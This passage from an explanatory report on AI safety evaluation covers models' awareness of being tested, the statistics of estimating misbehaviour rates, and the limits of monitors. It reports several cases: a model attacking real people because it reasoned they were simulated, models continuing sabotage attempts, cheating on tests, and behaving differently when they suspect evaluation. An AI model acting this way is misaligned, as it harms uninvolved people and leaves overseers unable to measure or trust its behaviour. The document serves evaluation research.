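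The measured rate of suspicion also depends on which attempts researchers count. The model running a Petri test can go back to an earlier point and try another approach, and it often does so after the tested model refuses or remarks that it may be in a test. Counting only the final attempt would leave out many of those remarks. Souly and colleagues therefore record suspicion separately for the final attempt, for any attempt and as an average over all attempts.

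Across the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

By Anthropic's own measure, evaluation awareness has increased in its newer models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that it appeared in 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic counts a transcript only if readings of the model's internal state connect its awareness of a test to something it chose to do, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Souly and colleagues. Such readings are useful because, as Anthropic says of Mythos 5, models don't always put this awareness into words.

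cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, in either direction. The possible effect is large. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and suspects one in 90% of cases. Its measured rate of misbehaviour would then be one tenth of its rate when unsuspecting. If 1,000 test runs showed no misbehaviour, only 100 of them would be informative, and the unsuspecting rate could still be about 3%, where 1,000 informative runs would have put the limit at 0.3%. That is the worst case. A model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it, and may behave the same way regardless.

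Models may also be most likely to suspect a test where that suspicion most weakens the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts. The share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy.

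A model can also make the opposite mistake and believe that real people are part of a test. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

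### Estimating rates from real use

Even a perfectly realistic test measures only how a model behaves in the situations it includes. How often a model misbehaves in use also depends on how often those situations arise:

rate in use = sum over situations of P(situation) × P(misbehaviour|situation)

Whoever writes a test set chooses the first factor, how often the situation arises, just as the clinic chose its share of urgent messages. In later tests, UK AISI gave models the chance to continue a sabotage attempt. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. If such a situation arose once in 1,000 real tasks, a 7% rate would mean 70 cases per million tasks. If it arose once in 100,000, there would be fewer than one case per million.

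Developers can estimate the overall rate more directly by running a monitor over real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring of this kind for the company's internal use of its models. However, the number of flags alone is a poor guide to the rate. Suppose a monitor with 95% sensitivity flags 0.05% of conversations. If its false-positive rate is 0.040%, about one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. If its false-positive rate is 0.049%, about one in 95,000 is. To estimate prevalence from flags, as the clinic does, developers would need to know the monitor's error rates more precisely than anyone is likely to.

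Reviewers can read the flagged conversations to find out how many are harmful, but this doesn't show how many harmful ones the monitor missed. In the earlier example, a monitor flags 5,095 of a million conversations, and 95 of those flagged are harmful. If reviewers also read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones, up to about 300 could remain among the other 985,000. The true total could therefore be anywhere from 95 to nearly 400, and the monitor's sensitivity anywhere from 24% to 100%. Reading the unflagged conversations would also raise the privacy problem that led developers to generate examples.

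For this reason, UK AISI describes its counts of cheating by models during its tests as lower bounds. It checked its monitor against real examples of cheating that people had found by hand, which is an advantage over using generated ones. But people may find obvious cheating more easily than subtle cheating, in which case the monitor's estimated sensitivity would be too high.

Monitoring is also likely to get harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the monitor for an AI agent is typically another AI agent that reviews its actions and reasoning text. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. A fall in detected cases could then mean that models are behaving better or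 that monitors are missing more.

Traffic monitoring works only after release. Re-enacting logged tasks, as Souly and colleagues did to check their simulation, could give an estimate of how often a model misbehaves before release, because the logs contain situations in roughly their real proportions. But the summaries used for re-enactment leave out details, a language model still invents the responses, and old logs contain only what people asked of earlier models. Rare misbehaviour also takes many runs to find. If a model misbehaves in one task in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that replaying 1,000 tasks will reveal no misbehaviour.

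Real use can produce situations that test designers hadn't thought of. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as these incidents showed. It has since added a test with a misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules.
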